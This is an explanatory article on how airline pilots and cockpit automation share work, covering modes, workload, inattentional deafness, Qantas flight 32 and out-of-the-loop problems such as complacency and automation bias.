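# Human-machine teaming on the flight deck: overload, startle and the pilot's role in automated flight

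## What an automated flight deck does and what is left to the crew

Human-machine teaming in aviation concerns how pilots and cockpit equipment share the work of a flight. The flight deck (cockpit) of a modern airliner seats two pilots, but automation moves the controls for most of the flight. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that performs on its own a function a person used to perform. On today's airliners, it mostly follows fixed rules that engineers wrote.

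*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, states that advances in automation have contributed significantly to safety and that airline pilots have gone from flying by hand to spending most of their time monitoring systems. The two pilots remain responsible for the whole flight, and they have to step in when the equipment fails or does something they did not intend. Their job now combines long periods of monitoring with occasional, sometimes urgent, demands to act, and most of the difficulties that researchers in this field study come from that combination.

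### One flight, from gate to runway

Consider a routine flight in a Boeing 777, a large twin-engined jet. (Airbus uses other names for some of the parts, and a few of them behave differently, but the general layout is similar.)

At the gate, the pilots type the route, the aircraft's weight, the cruising altitude and the forecast winds into the flight management computer. The computer uses these to calculate speeds, fuel use, the altitude at each point along the route and where the descent should begin. Pilots mostly enter the data correctly, but the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, cites a 2015 International Air Transport Association publication in which pilots had failed to notice 44 percent of the entry and usage errors in one set of reports. This figure does not measure how often a typical crew makes such errors.

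On the runway, one pilot presses a switch, and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, moves the thrust levers to the take-off setting. The pilot keeps the aircraft straight and raises the nose by hand.

Even when a pilot flies a 777 by hand, computers interpret the pilot's inputs, as the CNN reporter Muntean notes in *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026). The aircraft is fly-by-wire, so moving the control column sends an electrical signal to flight control computers, which calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. These computers also provide envelope protection, which resists commands that would make the aircraft fly too slowly or too fast, or bank too steeply. If a 777 pilot pulls towards a stall, the column gets heavier, but the pilot can still override the resistance by pulling harder. An Airbus with all its flight control computers working does not go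 past the limit however hard the pilot pulls.

A few hundred feet up, the pilot switches on the autopilot, which takes over pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right). The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter for light aircraft, describes two ways to use an autopilot, which also apply to airliners. The autopilot can hold a heading and an altitude by itself, or it can follow a course from the navigation equipment.

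The pilot chooses where the targets come from. When the aircraft follows the flight management computer, the pilot has set a long-term goal and the computer supplies one target after another. *Automatic Flight*, a reference article for pilots, calls this strategic operation. In tactical operation, the pilot sets short-term targets directly. For example, when an air traffic controller asks for a left turn to a heading of 270 degrees, the pilot dials 270 into a window on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons just below the windscreen, and presses the heading button to make the aircraft turn.

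Each of these arrangements is a mode, a state of the automation that determines what it controls and to what target. Modes can differ in ways that are easy to miss. In one kind of climb, the engines stay at a fixed thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In level cruise, the autopilot uses the nose to hold the altitude, and the autothrottle holds the speed. The speed window may show the same number in both cases, but a pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed during that climb will expect the thrust levers to move when the speed drops, and they will stay where they are.

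The flight mode annunciator is a strip usually at the top of each pilot's main flight display. It shows which thrust, lateral and vertical modes are active and which are armed, meaning that they will take over once some condition is met. Training programmes teach pilots to check the strip after pressing a button to confirm that the system is doing what they intended, according to the reference article *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*.

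Modes also change without any action by the crew. As the 777 climbs, its vertical navigation mode follows the path from the flight management computer until that path conflicts with the altitude set in the panel window. The aircraft then levels off at the panel's altitude, and a few letters on the annunciator change. Boeing research described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude from the flight plan. Pilots also failed to detect 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly surrounds each new mode on the display. Many of those misses presumably did no harm, since a pilot who expects a change may not look for it. Still, that is a high rate for the one display whose purpose is to show what the automation is doing.

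In the cruise, the autopilot follows the route and the autothrottle holds the speed. The pilots talk to controllers, compare the fuel with the plan and look at the weather ahead. The central alerting display (EICAS on a Boeing, ECAM on an Airbus), in the middle of the instrument panel, combines engine readings with a list of fault messages. Colour and sound show how urgent each message is. Red marks a warning that calls for immediate action, and amber marks something less pressing. If a pump fails, the equipment detects the fault and displays an amber message naming it, and the crew work through the matching checklist. On most aircraft, the pilots still do most of the switching.

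The descent begins where the computer calculated it should, unless a controller wants it earlier or later. Controllers often do, and the pilots then go back to the panel and dial in headings and altitudes one at a time. Near the airport they arm the approach mode, and the autopilot picks up two radio beams that mark the line to the runway and the slope down to it. On most days the pilot flying switches the autopilot off in the last few minutes and lands by hand. In fog, at a suitably equipped airport, the autopilot can land the aircraft while the crew watch, ready to break off the landing.

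### Two pilots, two jobs

At any moment, one of the two pilots is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. These roles are separate from the ranks of captain and first officer, and crews commonly swap them from one flight to the next. In the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any departure from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. That pilot usually also works the radio.

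The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, traces the change to 2003 guidance in which the FAA reasoned that it made more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing. The committee had in mind accidents such as Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214, in which crews did not notice or respond to what was happening to the flight path.

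The pilots divide the work the same way whether the autopilot is on or off. Under FAA guidance, the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft and should hand over control before starting anything distracting. One pilot assigns control aloud, the other accepts it, and they exchange a short summary of the aircraft's state. The pilot monitoring calls out a deviation before taking control. If the aircraft is slightly above the slope on final approach, for example, the pilot monitoring says "one dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two such calls in a row, the pilot monitoring takes control and climbs away for another attempt.

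### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up. It is low in the cruise and high on the approach, when controllers' instructions, checklists and mode changes all arrive within a few minutes. The FAA calls an environment high-workload when competing demands force the crew to prioritize tasks, and gives instrument flight below 10,000 feet on arrival or departure as an example. Under these conditions, pilots usually neglect some task. Some airlines have their pilots read every mode change aloud, and the FAA reports that this worked well until workload rose. Pilots then sometimes dropped the callouts, at about the time the check was most useful.

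Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the approach, a pilot might see that the speed is ten knots high, understand that a tailwind is pushing the aircraft along, and anticipate that it will be too fast at the runway unless somebody slows it now. A pilot can notice the extra speed without understanding its cause or anticipating its effect.

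Taking work off the crew sometimes leaves them more capacity to understand the situation. But doing a task is also a way of keeping track of it, so a pilot with very little to do in the cruise may have a poorer grasp of the aircraft's state than a busier one.

### What automation can do, and how much of it

The word "automated" covers quite different kinds of work by the 777's systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a classification that is still the usual starting point. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it can do each to any degree from not at all to completely. The flight just described includes an example of each.

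| Function | Example | What the equipment does | What it leaves to the crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Weather radar | Scans the sky ahead and displays the echoes from rain | Working out what the echoes mean for the route |
| Analysing information | Fuel prediction in the flight management computer | Calculates the fuel that will remain at the destination | Judging whether that is enough |
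| Choosing an action | Collision avoidance system | Selects a climb or a descent to miss another aircraft | Flying the manoeuvre |
| Carrying out an action | Autothrottle | Adjusts thrust to hold a speed | Choosing the speed, or the source of it, and checking the result |

The sorting is not perfectly clean. A weather radar that colours heavy rain red has already done some analysis.

The paper drew on a ten-step scale of degrees of automation from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At step 1 the person gets no help. At step 4 the equipment suggests a single option, at step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At step 10 it acts and ignores the person.

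The collision avoidance system shows why it helps to grade each function separately. It tracks nearby aircraft, calculates which of them are on a converging path and selects one manoeuvre, all without the crew. On most airliners a pilot then has to fly the climb or descent within seconds, but on some Airbus models the autopilot can fly it. A single score for "how automated" would obscure the fact that selecting the manoeuvre is equally automated in both cases and only flying it differs. The FAA takes a compatible view for practical reasons. It advises airlines against defining rigid levels of automation between "everything on" and "everything off", because pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently and in many combinations.

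Parasuraman and colleagues intended the scheme for designers, who would judge a given degree of automation mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the equipment less often than its actual reliability warrants) and skill. The secondary criteria were the equipment's reliability and the harm a wrong action would do. By these criteria, a designer could sensibly automate information gathering almost completely but automate the choice of action much less.

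### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in a controlled process by its relation to a repeating loop of observing, deciding and acting. Just after take-off, the pilot flying is "in the loop" because they must keep adjusting the nose to hold it where it should be. In the cruise, the autopilot makes the adjustments, and the flight would continue for a good while if nobody touched anything. The same pilot is now "on the loop", monitoring the autopilot and able to overrule it.

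If the aircraft starts to descend an hour later and the pilot cannot say which mode is active or why the aircraft is descending, the pilot is out of the loop. The term covers a supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing or has lost the skill to take over from it.

Whether a pilot is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how people have arranged the work, which anyone can see from the panel, but being "out" of the loop is a state of the pilot that no cockpit instrument shows. A pilot can drift from on the loop to out of it without any switch changing position, which is part of what makes long spells of monitoring hazardous. Usage is also looser than these definitions suggest. When the FAA advises pilots to "stay in the loop by mentally flying the aircraft" with the autopilot on, it means keeping up with the aircraft, which a pilot on the loop can and should do. Even a routine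 duty can interfere with that. One airline required an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet, just when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely to arrive, and dropped the rule after realising that it took one of the two pilots away at a critical point.

### Fixed rules and AI systems

Nearly everything on the flight so far ran on rules written by people. Those rules can interact in ways that surprise a crew, but an engineer can afterwards identify the rule that made the aircraft level off. An AI system, in the sense used here, is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning or automated reasoning. With machine learning, the developers choose the examples and the training method, and there may be no single rule that explains what the system did. But Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher whom Muntean interviewed, said that existing cockpit automation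 works "within a narrowly defined scope", whereas developers design the newer AI-assisted systems for a wider variety of unexpected situations.

Muntean flew with one such system, made by the start-up Merlin Labs, in a small Cessna Caravan. The system processed spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "authorize", the aircraft turned. This is step 5 on the ten-step scale, where the system proposes an action and the person approves it.

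AI and autonomy are separate matters, though. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer COMAC flew a 19-seat electric airliner with two pilots and a test engineer aboard. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Avion électrique* (2026) describes an autonomous system flying the aircraft while the pilots monitored it and could take back control. That design puts the pilots on the loop, but it doesn't show that the system uses AI, since a system can fly on its own using only fixed rules.

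How pilots and AI systems should divide the work is already a practical question, because companies are testing AI functions in cockpits while regulators are still writing the rules. The start-up Beacon AI reported 20 hours of flights with its pilot assistant on US Air Force tankers, according to UA.News' *US Air Force tests AI assistant on three KC-46As*. The assistant supplies information and does not control the aircraft. Airbus has an agreement with the French firm Mistral AI and counts pilot assistance among the first uses it foresees, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments had closed in March, that the agency had yet to respond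 to them, and that a second proposal would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also extended its technical guidance from AI that assists or cooperates with people to "advanced automation", in which the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. The US and European agencies plan to have their leaders regularly review work on flight deck automation, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

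## Cognitive overload: when tasks and alerts exceed what a crew can handle

When equipment fails on an airliner, the pilots may have to respond to alerts, run checklists, handle radio calls and fly the aircraft, all within the same minute. Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more capacity or time than a person has, so the person delays some tasks, drops others or does them badly.

A pilot who talks, sets flaps and checks speeds for ten minutes without a pause on a routine approach is busy, but not overloaded as long as each task gets done on time. Time pressure comes from the situation, so a pilot who has seconds to start an emergency descent is short of time even with nothing else to do. Stress is a reaction in the person. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, trace acute stress to novelty or threat,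 to which the body responds by releasing hormones that help it cope. A pilot who has finished every checklist and is waiting to land on a damaged wheel may be very stressed and still have capacity to spare. Overload without stress is harder to spot, because a pilot absorbed in one task may feel fine while another goes undone.

### Counting the seconds

Engineers can estimate overload in advance by listing the tasks in a given period and dividing the time they require by the time available. Suppose an engine fails shortly after take-off. The table lists the pilot monitoring's tasks for the next minute in a sensible order of priority, with durations invented for illustration.

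| Task for the pilot monitoring | Seconds required | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the speed, flight path and active modes | 10 | 10 |
| Silence the warning and read the alert aloud | 8 | 18 |
| Confirm with the pilot flying which engine failed and set its thrust lever to idle | 8 | 26 |
| Work through the next steps of the checklist | 18 | 44 |
| Tell the controller and listen to the reply | 14 | 58 |
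| Answer a call from the cabin | 12 | 70 |
| Read a second alert and decide whether it matters | 10 | 80 |

The ratio is 80 divided by 60, or 1.33. The first five tasks fit, and the cabin call and the second alert have to wait. This holds only if the pilot keeps to the order. If the pilot answers the cabin first because the chime is insistent, the call to the controller no longer fits.

The other pilot can take on some of the work. If flying by hand takes 45 seconds of the minute, the pilot flying has 15 seconds left and can take the cabin call. The pilot monitoring then has 68 seconds of work, so the second alert still has to wait. Together the pilots have 125 seconds of work and only 120 seconds to do it. If the autopilot is working and the pilot flying needs only 25 seconds to supervise it, that pilot can take both the cabin call and the second alert, and both pilots can finish within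 the minute. But the pilot monitoring still has 58 seconds of work, and a single misheard radio frequency would use up the remaining two seconds.

The arithmetic counts visible actions, so it leaves out most of the time a pilot spends wondering why the second alert appeared. It also assumes that a person does one thing at a time, although people can combine some tasks quite well.

### Which tasks get in each other's way

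Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers behind the four-function classification of automation, developed multiple-resource theory to explain which tasks people can combine. In this theory, a person has several partly separate pools of capacity. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do the two codes in which people handle information, one for words and one for positions and movements. The pools also differ by stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking draw on one pool, and responding by hand or voice draws on another. Two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, code or stage.

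A pilot can usually steer towards a heading by hand while listening to a controller, because steering mostly uses the eyes, spatial judgement and the hands, while listening uses the ears and language. Reading a checklist while listening to the controller is harder. Although the tasks use different senses, both require understanding words, and the pilot may have to reread a line or ask for a repeat. Reading a checklist and a new alert at the same time is harder still, because both tasks use the eyes and language at the same stage of mental processing.

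Wickens later turned the theory into a rough calculation:

*predicted interference = total demand of the two tasks + conflict between the resources they use*

The first term is there because two very hard tasks can interfere badly even when they share little. The result predicts how much performance will suffer overall, but not which task will suffer, since that depends on what the pilot chooses to protect.

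The theory gives designers a reason to use sound for urgent alerts, since a pilot's eyes are usually occupied. It also exposes a limit of the timeline, because two pairs of tasks can take the same time but differ a good deal in how well one person can do them together.

### Measuring workload

Nobody can observe workload directly. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) group the usual ways of estimating it into self-ratings, task performance and signals from the body.

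The best-known rating is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the pilot scores six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, the pilot also picks which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. If a pilot rates mental demand at 80 and picks it five times, it adds about 27 points to the overall score.

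Such a score is easy to collect, but one number for a whole approach can hide the minute in which the pilot fell behind. People are also imperfect judges of what they missed. In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) had pilots respond to test sounds while flying a real light aircraft. The pilots' estimates of how many sounds they had caught were off by 12.8 percentage points on average, and by 40.6 in the worst case.

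A secondary task can measure workload without asking for the pilot's opinion. The experimenter adds a small task, such as pressing a button at each tone, and treats slow or missed responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. According to multiple-resource theory, however, the result depends on the task added, so responses to tones might not reveal an overload that is mainly visual. A pilot can also keep responding to the tones at the expense of flying. The extra task adds to the workload, so it is unsuitable for a real emergency.

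Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be measured continuously without requiring any response from the pilot. But these signals are noisy, and they change for reasons other than mental workload. Pupils widen in dim light, for example, and fear speeds up the heart. Wen and colleagues cite research in which activity at the front of the brain rose as a memory task became harder, then fell once the task exceeded the person's capacity. A moderate reading could therefore come from someone who is working comfortably or someone who is overloaded.

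### Fixed attention and unheard alarms

An overloaded pilot often gives nearly all their attention to one problem, rather than doing everything slightly worse. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami at night when they became occupied with a landing gear light that had failed to come on. Someone apparently nudged the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold, and the aircraft began a slow descent. A chime sounded as it left its altitude, but nobody on the cockpit recording reacted, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. The fault was small and the aircraft was working, but the crew failed to divide their attention so that someone was reliably watching the altitude.

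The unanswered chime is part of a wider pattern that researchers call inattentional deafness, the failure to perceive an audible sound because attention is elsewhere. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 general aviation pilots, who fly light aircraft rather than airliners, make two landings in a simulator. An alarm sounded during both landings, once by itself and once while the pilot was dealing with windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. All 28 noticed the alarm when it sounded alone, but 11 (39 percent) did not report it or react appropriately during the windshear.

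Eight of the 11 pilots met the windshear first, and only three had already made the calm landing and heard the alarm there. Hearing the alarm once before seems to have helped, which suggests that expectation matters as well as workload. Dehais and colleagues recommend training with such cases. The 39 percent is a rough figure because each pilot met only one alarm per landing. A pilot who heard the alarm but decided to ignore it could also look much like one who never heard it.

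Callan, Dehais and colleagues studied the question in flight. Thirteen pilots and student pilots, averaging about 100 hours of experience, flew a four-seat aeroplane for roughly an hour with an instructor beside them. A short chirp sounded every two to five seconds, and the pilot had to press a button on the control stick whenever it swept in the direction that counted as an alarm. About 180 of some 900 chirps were alarms. Meanwhile, the instructor sent the pilots to a grass airstrip that was hard to find, simulated engine failures and had them fly low circuits. The pilots caught 61.9 percent of the alarms, with individual scores ranging from 35 to 84 percent.

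That is not the rate at which airline crews miss real warnings. The pilots were inexperienced, the chirps lasted a tenth of a second and signified nothing about the aircraft, and the researchers could exclude participants who missed too few for the analysis. A cockpit warning usually repeats and comes with a light or a message. The experiment is more useful for explaining why people miss sounds. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet and colleagues, 2015) lists two common explanations besides limited capacity: pilots stop trusting systems that give many false alarms, and they silence unpleasantly loud alarms before thinking about what they mean. Neither fits the flight experiment well, since the pilots had every reason to press the button and no alarm to silence. Recordings of brain activity showed that the response between 120 and 230 milliseconds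 after a chirp began was less consistently timed for missed chirps than for detected ones. That is early enough to suggest that the hearing of the sound was disturbed, before any considered decision to ignore it.

Other studies support the general effect but don't establish what causes it. In *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness*, 20 people directing simulated air traffic failed to report about 29 percent of alarm tones. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of animal sounds hidden in music, describes an earlier experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a hard one. Four later experiments, in which the load was auditory, found no such effect. That result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of multiple-resource theory, which predicts that a listening task interferes with hearing a tone more than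 a visual task does. One possible explanation, given in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, is that hard tasks also use up a central capacity that every sense depends on. If so, moving an alert from the screen to the loudspeaker helps only while some of that capacity remains.

An alarm's sound may also affect whether pilots notice it. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports that rough, harsh-sounding alarms helped to counter inattentional deafness under high workload. The study used a piloting-like task rather than a flight, and harsher alarms could again lead pilots to rush to silence them.

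### Detecting overload as it happens

A sensor might detect overload when pilots cannot reliably tell that they are overloaded. Wen and colleagues used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a headband shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software classified the readings as underload, optimal load or overload, separately for working memory, perception and attention, and an AI system adjusted its guidance accordingly. Eight licensed pilots tried the system on a preflight checklist in virtual reality. With the adaptive guidance, they spent more of the time in the optimal state for working memory and perception, and they finished faster.

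The study tested only eight people, on a pre-departure checklist with nothing going wrong. The workload result came from the same classifier that controlled the guidance, so the faster completion times are more independent evidence. Neither result shows how accurately the sensor would recognise an overloaded crew in flight.

The measurement is harder in a real cockpit. Callan and colleagues recorded pilots in the air with 64 electrodes each, of which only 26 on average gave usable signals. They could average responses over many chirps, but a cockpit monitor would have to work from a few seconds of data. Researchers in the air traffic study looked to eye measurements because brain responses to single sounds are so hard to pick out of the noise.

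Overload is also rare, which makes ordinary accuracy figures misleading. A hypothetical detector might correctly classify 90 percent of overloaded minutes and 90 percent of ordinary ones. On a two-hour flight with three overloaded minutes, it would catch about three and raise about 12 false alerts, so the crew would soon learn to ignore it.

### Work that automation adds at busy times

Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the 1980s as they moved to computerised cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces workload when it is already low and increases it when it is already high. In the cruise, the flight management computer does navigation that the pilots would have plenty of time to do themselves. But if a controller changes the runway ten minutes before landing, one pilot has to look down, select the new arrival, check the route the computer has built and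 correct the speeds and altitudes, while the other flies, talks and tries to verify the entries. Pilots can avoid some of this work by dialling headings and altitudes directly, but they have to decide to do so before they fall behind.

Alerting systems can produce a similar pattern. They require almost no attention on a normal day but create work after a serious failure. One faulty sensor can set off several alerts at once, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Wiener relied heavily on pilots' own reports, and the tendency he observed depends on how the automation is designed. For example, an autopilot that keeps working in an emergency frees one pilot to think.

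### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, which disabled or degraded hydraulics, brakes, flight controls, fuel pumps and the controls of the other engines. Much of what follows comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013).

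The captain, Richard de Crespigny, heard two bangs and pressed the buttons to hold altitude and heading. He expected the engines to reduce thrust automatically, but that function had failed, so he pulled the thrust levers back himself. The first message on the ECAM, the central alerting display, was for an overheating turbine. The procedure for this was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. Within those 30 seconds, as more messages arrived, the crew made an urgency call to the controller, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the display restarted the 30-second watch.

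Reported totals differ, partly because some are counts of messages and others are counts of checklists. David Evans, a check captain who was on the flight deck, recalled 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more afterwards. De Crespigny estimated that the crew faced more than 120 checklists, according to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016).

The ECAM helped the crew prioritise but did not shorten their work. It ranks alerts by their effect on safety, puts the procedure for the most serious alert first and interrupts a less serious one if something worse occurs. The crew are supposed to finish each procedure before starting the next. The first officer read each step aloud, carried it out and marked it complete, while de Crespigny flew the aircraft using the autopilot, which still worked.

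The aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel, so the crew decided to circle near Singapore while they worked, and they reviewed that decision often. They asked the controller for about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50. In terms of the timeline, they could do little to reduce the seconds required, so they increased the seconds available. A crew with an uncontrolled fire or very little fuel could not have done that.

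The crew also looked for confirmation from related systems before starting a checklist. In a reply to a reader on his website, de Crespigny (2012), in *QF32 Book*, wrote that his first rule was never to act on a single indication. He judged many of the checklists incorrect because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. Airbus, however, told the ATSB that every message matched a real condition of the aircraft. The two accounts conflict about the sensors, but following a checklist can be unwise even when the message that prompted it is correct. The crew declined to transfer more fuel because they did not trust the damaged fuel system to hold it. Their doubts about messages on the yellow hydraulic system, however, were mistaken. The damage seemed to be on the other system's side, but the yellow system had lost some of its backup.

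Eventually de Crespigny stopped going through what had failed and asked what still worked. *Learning from Success* quotes his recollection that he was tired of reacting to the display and "inverted the logic." So much had failed that the working systems made a shorter list, and the crew would be relying on those systems to land.

Five pilots were on the flight deck that day: the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a check captain in training and the check captain supervising him. Together they had more than 72,000 flying hours. According to Flight Safety Australia, de Crespigny had given those in the second row a standing order to look up if everyone in front was looking down, and down if everyone in front was looking up. This guarded against the whole crew fixing on one thing. The relief pilot walked through the cabin to inspect the wing and saw fuel streaming out. The supervising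 check captain helped make the announcements to passengers. The additional pilots calculated the landing distance on a spare laptop. Their first attempt gave no result, and the second, using the aircraft's actual weight, showed a margin of 100 metres on a 4,000-metre runway.

Even so, some tasks went undone. Cabin crew who had seen the damage tried to call the flight deck just after the failure and got no answer. When the airline sent a message about the fault reports it was receiving, the pilots had time only to acknowledge it.

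The aircraft landed an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, with nobody hurt. The ATSB concluded that the captain and first officer alone would probably have handled the emergency in much the same way, but might have stayed in the air longer or dropped tasks that were not essential to safety. That judgement is reasonable given the procedures and the crew's training, but nobody tested it. Airbus reproduced the damaged aircraft in a simulator the following April to study how it flew, but did not examine how pilots would cope with the messages.

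## Out of the loop: what happens to a pilot who only monitors

An emergency like the one on Qantas flight 32 gives a crew far too much to do, but for most of a long flight they have little to do except watch the automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that spending long periods monitoring weakens the abilities a person needs when the equipment fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from cockpits.

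She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe an irony as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. The operator keeps the job of watching the equipment and taking over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.
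3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the system behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. People maintain all of these by running the system themselves.
4. Automation takes away that practice.

If all this is true, the operator is least prepared when most needed, and the problem gets worse as the automation gets more reliable.

Bainbridge illustrates the loss of manual skill with an operator who has to move an industrial plant to a new setting. An experienced operator gets there smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Similarly, a pilot might pull the nose up too far after switching off the autopilot, then push it down too far. While the aircraft swings about, the pilot can't easily tell whether the cause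 is a fault or their own poor handling, and correcting the swings adds work.

Getting an up-to-date picture of what the aircraft is doing is a separate difficulty, because it takes time. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot may have only seconds to build that picture.

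The claim that automation takes the routine work and leaves the hard cases is only roughly true of airliners. Pilots still take off by hand and usually land by hand, so they keep practising both. Automation also handles some hard cases, such as landing in fog. Bainbridge herself cites a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think.

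### Watching for something that almost never happens

Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, in which people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell within the first half-hour but stayed well above zero, so "cannot" is too strong. A cockpit also offers more variety than Mackworth's clock, and it has two pilots and many alarms.

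Bainbridge agreed that operators had to rely on alarms for most monitoring, but asked who would notice if an alarm failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

She also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better. The person can't redo every calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Airline crews make a similar judgment when they check the computer's starting point for the descent. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for each thousand feet, so losing 30,000 feet takes about 90 miles. If the computer's figure is 60, a pilot should find out why. The check is crude, but it catches large errors and keeps the pilot thinking about the descent.

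Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the wings nearly level for a while as the speed fell. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. The crew knew the engine had lost power but had not realized how little control the autopilot had left. For such cases, Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should report unusual movements even while they are still compensating.

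### Four problems that look alike

"Out of the loop" covers several conditions that have different causes and different remedies.

| Problem | What is wrong | Cockpit example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost situation awareness | The pilot's picture of the aircraft is wrong or out of date | The crew of flight 006 did not realise how close the autopilot was to its limit |
| Complacency | The pilot checks the automation too rarely | After months of accurate fuel predictions, a pilot stops comparing them with the gauges |
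| Automation bias | The pilot follows automated advice, or the absence of an alert, in place of checking the evidence | A pilot shuts down an engine because of a fire message, although the engine's other readings are normal |
| Decayed skill | The pilot can no longer do the task well | A pilot knows that the map display has failed but struggles to navigate by radio beacons |

A pilot with decayed skill may know exactly what is happening. A complacent pilot may have a perfectly accurate picture for years, because the automation keeps being right. And a pilot can look at every display and still lose awareness. Endsley, whose work on situation awareness shaped much of this research, distinguishes failing to detect a fault from failing to understand the state of the system. Understanding takes knowledge as well as attention. Barshi (2024) notes that pilots have to know the sequence of states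 the automation passes through, including the brief transitions between them, in order to supervise it. (When a pilot misjudges which mode is active, the result is a mode error.)

The distinctions matter in practice because a few words from the other pilot can restore awareness, while restoring a skill takes practice.

### Complacency and automation bias

The best-known experiment on complacency suggests that it comes from how people divide their attention rather than from laziness. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught far fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, the problem largely disappeared. People seem to have shifted their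 attention to the manual tasks, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

In a 2010 review of this and later work, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Similarly, they found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

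Unlike a complacent pilot, who doesn't check the instruments, a pilot with automation bias may check them and still give the machine's advice too much weight. Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert appeared. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false engine fire message that the other engine indications contradicted. They shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered supporting evidence that had not been there.

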